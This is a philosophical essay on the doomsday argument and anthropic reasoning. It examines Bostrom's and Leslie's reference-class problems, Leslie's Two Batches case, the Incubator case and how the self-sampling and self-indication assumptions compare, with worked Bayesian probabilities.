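In one of Bostrom's counterexamples, a woman with haemophilia counts the haemophiliacs born before her and concludes, as in the doomsday argument, that there won't be vastly more of them. Bostrom thinks this sounds plausible only because we assume that haemophiliacs will remain a roughly constant share of humanity. If gene therapy might eliminate the condition long before humanity dies out, she has no special reason to expect that it will just because that would make her own position among haemophiliacs more typical.

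A narrow class can also give absurd results. If it includes only people born on or after the day you were born, you are among its first members and should expect humanity to end almost at once. Leslie replied that extinction in any particular week has such a low prior probability that the argument can't make it likely.

To show that low priors are not enough, Bostrom considers the people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA, assuming that this group will die out exactly when humanity does. An estimate of when one group ends is then also an estimate for the other, but the two classes give different answers. Suppose that 60 billion humans have been born so far, that one billion of them have known about Crick and Watson, and that everyone born from now on will. You give a prior of 25% to 10 billion more people being born and 75% to 1,000 billion more.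 In the doomsday argument, the chance of having your birth rank is one divided by the size of the class. Your credence in early extinction should therefore rise to about 83% if the class is all humans, and to about 97% if it is only those who know about Crick and Watson. Both calculations start from the same prior, so adjusting it can't make them agree. Bostrom concludes that one person at one time can't use several classes for the same inference.

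Bostrom doesn't think there has to be a single correct reference class. In *Observation Selection Theory*, he suspects that the choice will always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior, although one shouldn't put observers in different classes because of irrelevant differences. Neal rejects the comparison. He argues that a prior expresses a belief about the world, whereas a choice of reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, which shouldn't affect what anyone believes about the facts.

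Two women in Leslie's experiment could agree about the plan, the numbers and the priors, and still assign probabilities of 50% and 99.94% to the large batch being female, because they chose different reference classes. Bostrom can reply that the difference in sex is irrelevant, but his argument for that assumes Leslie's verdict. The couples who cannot agree give him a reason that doesn't depend on that verdict.

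## Whether the order of the batches matters

In Leslie's plan, the three people come first and the five thousand follow many centuries later. Suppose the planners reverse the schedule and rear the five thousand first. The woman knows this, but she doesn't know the dates or which sex makes up the large batch. With the wide class, her calculation doesn't change, because SSA depends only on how many members of the class are women. She is still 99.94% confident that the large batch is female, as she would be if the planners reared both batches in the same year.

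Reversing the order of the batches changes only a participant's estimate of when she lives. She is almost certainly in the large batch, which comes in the later century under Leslie's schedule and in the earlier one under the reversed schedule.

This result depends on counting people not yet born. Suppose the woman counts only those born by her own time. Under Leslie's schedule, if the large batch is female, she is one of 5,000 women who come after three men. If it is male, she is one of three women and nobody else has been born. Women make up nearly everyone so far in the first case and everyone in the second, so her credence that the large batch is female stays at about 50%. Under the reversed schedule, a large female batch means that everyone so far is a woman, while a large male batch means that she and two other women come after 5,000 men. Her credence is then 99.94%. The order would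 therefore matter greatly if future people didn't count, but Emeralds is a good reason to include people from other centuries.

### Knowing one's place in the order

The order also matters once the woman knows which batch she is in. If she learns that she is in the first batch, then under Leslie's schedule she is one of the three, and the large batch must be male. Under the reversed schedule, she is in the large batch herself, so it must be female.

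People who consider the doomsday argument already know roughly where they come in the order of human births. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom puts our birth rank at about 60 billion and compares two hypotheses, that there will be 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion. Suppose you initially give the smaller total a credence of 5%. With all humans in the reference class, Bayes' theorem gives:

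P(200 billion | rank 60 billion) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion), or about 98%.

The woman's place in the order rules out one of the two plans, whereas your rank is compatible with both totals. Your rank favours the smaller total only because you were a thousand times as likely to have that rank if the total is a thousand times smaller.

Bostrom relied in 1996 on the amnesia chamber, a case from Leslie's book, to justify treating a known rank in this way. The case works like his later reply to Greenberg about someone who forgets her birth rank. In 1996 he thought it made no essential difference that we have always known roughly when we live.

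Bostrom was more cautious in *Anthropic Bias*. He imagines a Mr Simpson who draws ball 7 from an urn that was equally likely to contain ten balls or a million, and who insists that the odds are still even. We can correct Mr Simpson by asking how likely he thought he was to draw ball 7, for each size of urn, before he looked at the ball.

To use this method for the doomsday argument, we need a situation in which Simpson has no idea how many humans came before him but otherwise knows as much as he does now, including enough about germ warfare and asteroids to estimate the risk of extinction. He must also agree that in this situation he should spread his credence evenly over all his possible birth ranks. Bostrom doubts that anyone has described such a situation.

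He considers one attempt involving aliens, in which scientists tell Simpson that there are probably a million intelligent species much like ours. Simpson then no longer knows his rank among all observers, but he still knows that he is about the 60 billionth human. He can therefore refuse to spread his credence evenly over positions within the human species, which leaves the doomsday argument without the probabilities it requires. Two Batches avoids this difficulty, because a woman could easily forget her sex and still know everything else about the plan.

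### When the number of people is uncertain

In the doomsday argument, the total number of people also depends on which hypothesis is true, whereas Two Batches has 5,003 people on either plan. Bostrom connects the two kinds of case with *Incubator*, which adds beards to the coin-tossing machine he used to illustrate SIA. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one man, with a black beard. If it lands heads, it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Each man wakes in the dark, knowing all this, and later the lights come on.

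In *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom argues that a man who sees that his beard is black has at least some evidence for tails, because a white beard would have proved heads. Under SSA, he had a 50% chance of a black beard if the coin landed heads and was certain to have one if it landed tails, so his credence in tails should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. If he also accepts SIA, his credence in tails starts at 1/3, because heads would produce more people, and rises to 1/2.

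One can change Two Batches in the same way. The following variant is an illustration, and neither Leslie nor Bostrom uses it. The planners rear three people and then toss a fair coin to decide whether to rear five thousand more. Nobody else exists. You learn that you are in the first batch. With the wide class, which now contains everyone the planners ever rear, SSA gives:

P(nobody follows | first batch) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/5003) = 5003/5006, or about 99.94%.

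If you also accept SIA, then before you learn your batch, the odds are 5,003 to 3 that five thousand people follow. Learning that you are in the first batch favours the other outcome by the same ratio, so your probability that they follow is 1/2.

| Reasoning | Incubator: credence in tails, in the dark | Incubator: credence in tails, on seeing a black beard | Coin variant: credence that nobody follows, before learning the batch | Coin variant: credence that nobody follows, on learning it is the first |
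|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5003/5006 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5006 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, the 99.94% depends on the three existing however the coin lands and being a tiny minority if the others exist too, not on which batch comes first. If the coin decided whether five thousand people lived *before* the three, someone who knew she was one of the three would get the same answer. If instead five thousand people were certain to exist and the coin decided whether another three followed, someone who knew she was one of the five thousand would put the probability that the three never exist at barely above 50%.

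The figure also depends on who else is in the reference class. With a billion outsiders, you would be very unlikely to be one of the three however the coin landed, and five thousand extra people would hardly change that probability. Your credence that nobody follows would be almost exactly 50%, even without SIA. Bostrom pointed out in 1996 that the number of people who exist regardless of the coin matters in such cases. Outsiders made no difference in the original Two Batches because the total number of people was fixed.

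Olum defends SIA by comparing two ways of recruiting people for an experiment. In the first, as in Neal's example, the experimenters choose people at random from a large pool, so being chosen is evidence that the experiment is large. In the second, they have promised to include you whatever happens, so being chosen is no evidence of the experiment's size. In the coin variant, SSA without SIA gives the answer that would be right for someone with such a promise. But at most three people could have been promised a place whichever way the coin landed, and Olum objects that the others have no grounds for reasoning as if they had been.

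Bostrom replies with his Presumptuous Philosopher case. Physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times as likely to be true. Bostrom thinks this is absurd. The coin variant has a milder version of the problem. Before you learn your batch, SIA makes you 99.94% confident that a fair coin landed on the side that creates five thousand more people. SSA without SIA makes you just as confident that it landed on the other side once you know that you are in the first batch.

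### Firm plans and open futures

Leslie's description of Two Batches begins with a "firm plan", and the calculation depends heavily on the plan being firm. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the planners would give up after the first batch. If they did, and that batch was female, the reference class would contain only three women, so everyone in it would be female. Under SSA, this possibility lowers a woman's credence that the planners intended the large batch to be female from 99.94% to about 90%. With a 50% chance of giving up, her credence falls to just under 50%. Under SIA, it stays above 99.8% in both cases, because SIA gives little weight to a world with only three people.

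A firm plan also settles how many people there will be, while the length of human history may depend on chance events that haven't happened yet. Leslie thought this possibility weakened the doomsday argument. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), he recommended a "weakened form" of the argument that allows for the world's probable indeterminism, but still held that people who accept it should become more worried about extinction. In *Infinitely Long Afterlives and the Doomsday Argument* (2008), he used the same idea to defend the hope of an endless afterlife, which would make us extraordinarily early in our existence. He suggested that if the world is non-deterministic, an argument of this kind may not be able to support a strongly pessimistic conclusion.

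Leslie's reservation also applies to Bostrom's story about Eve, who would have a vast number of descendants if she became pregnant. If she reasons by SSA and includes them all in her reference class, she should think pregnancy almost impossible, however much she knows about human reproduction, because having so many descendants would make her improbably early among humans. Leslie disagreed because he held that this kind of reasoning works smoothly only if the world is deterministic.

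The coin variant raises the same problem if the planners haven't tossed the coin yet. The three people in the first batch could even toss it themselves. Under SSA with the wide class, they should be 99.94% confident about how a fair coin will land.

Olum suspects that determinism matters to Leslie because it affects whether people can be assigned to places at random. With a firm plan for 5,003 people, the planners could shuffle a list of names before rearing anyone, giving each person an equal chance of every place. They can't do this if an undetermined coin decides whether there will be a second batch, because they have to fill the first three places before they know how many places there will be. If they could predict the coin, they could assign everyone at random to the right number of places.

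In a footnote to *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says only that he doesn't accept Leslie's view. But his reply to Greenberg also answers Olum's version of that view. SSA doesn't require a lottery or, as Bostrom puts it, a "time-travelling stochastic stork", so it doesn't matter that nobody could assign people to places at random.

Leslie's worry also arises without a lottery. If the future is open, there may be no fact yet about how many humans there will be, and one can hardly be a typical member of a population whose size is unsettled. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, answers this kind of objection by appealing to B-theories of time, on which past, present and future are equally real, so people born centuries from now exist as much as we do. He argues that rejecting this picture would mean treating much of modern physics, including special relativity, as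 fundamentally incomplete.

His answer shows that indeterminism isn't enough to support Leslie's view. It could be a fact that five thousand people will follow even if the present state of the world leaves that to chance. Leslie needs the stronger claim that there is not yet a fact about whether they will. Olum also notices that tying the doomsday argument to chance has the odd consequence that the risk of extinction would seem to depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, a quantum coin toss has both outcomes, so both populations exist, and defenders of the argument agree that it then fails.

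### Classes that change with what one knows

Bostrom eventually found a way to avoid such confidence about fair coins without accepting SIA or denying that there are facts about the future. In *Observation Selection Theory*, he applies self-sampling to observer-moments instead of whole observers, so that one should reason as if one's present moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. Different moments in the same person's life can then have different reference classes.

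Bostrom returns to Incubator, letting the men spend an hour in the dark and an hour with the lights on, and counts each hour as one observer-moment. A man knows that his beard is black in one of the two moments if the coin lands tails, and in one of four if it lands heads. If all the moments are in one reference class, a man who sees his black beard should again have 2/3 credence in tails. But if his class contains only moments at which someone knows that he has a black beard, his observation was certain on either outcome, and his credence in tails is 1/2.

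This seems to conflict with the earlier argument that the man should decide in the dark what a black beard would show and then update when he sees it. Bostrom replies that the man's information changes in another way when the lights come on. In the dark, he knew that he was at a moment when he didn't know his beard's colour. That is no longer true, so his new evidence isn't just his old evidence plus the colour. He may therefore use a different reference class and isn't bound by his earlier conditional credences.

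In the coin variant, someone who has learned that she is in the first batch can likewise use a reference class containing only the moments at which people know this. She was then certain to find herself in the first batch however the coin landed, so her credence that nobody follows can stay at 1/2. Bostrom permits this answer but doesn't require it, and anyone willing to accept the consequences for Eve and the coin can keep the broader class. Someone who knows her birth rank and wants to resist the doomsday argument has the same choice.

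The woman in Two Batches might try to use this freedom too. She knows that she is female and the men know that they are male, so she could put herself and the men in separate classes. Her class would then contain only women, and her credence would be 1/2.

Her reasons for doing so are weaker, though. In Incubator, a man with a white beard knows that the coin landed heads, and in the coin variant, people who know they are in the second batch also know how the coin landed, so they no longer face the question that the others are trying to answer. The men in Two Batches are just as uncertain as the women, and they can follow the same rule of betting that the large batch shares their sex. Bostrom tentatively suggests choosing rules by the expected fraction of those applying them who will be right, and by that standard men and women belong in the same reference class. He also prefers the broader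 class in Blackbeards & Whitebeards, where the total is fixed as it is here.

The planners decide which sex goes with which batch before anyone in the experiment exists, so the woman's 99.94% confidence is about a past decision and involves no strange prediction. In the coin variant, people in the first batch can be equally confident about a toss that hasn't happened yet.

Even so, Bostrom's revision removes one argument for Leslie's verdict. Without it, a woman who had forgotten her sex would have to favour a large female batch once she learned that she was female. If her reference class can change when she learns her sex, she can refuse to update that way, just as the man with the black beard can. Bostrom says that irrelevant differences shouldn't put observers in separate classes, but he concedes that "relevant" may have no exact definition. A woman who insisted that her sex was relevant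 would therefore break no precise rule of his.
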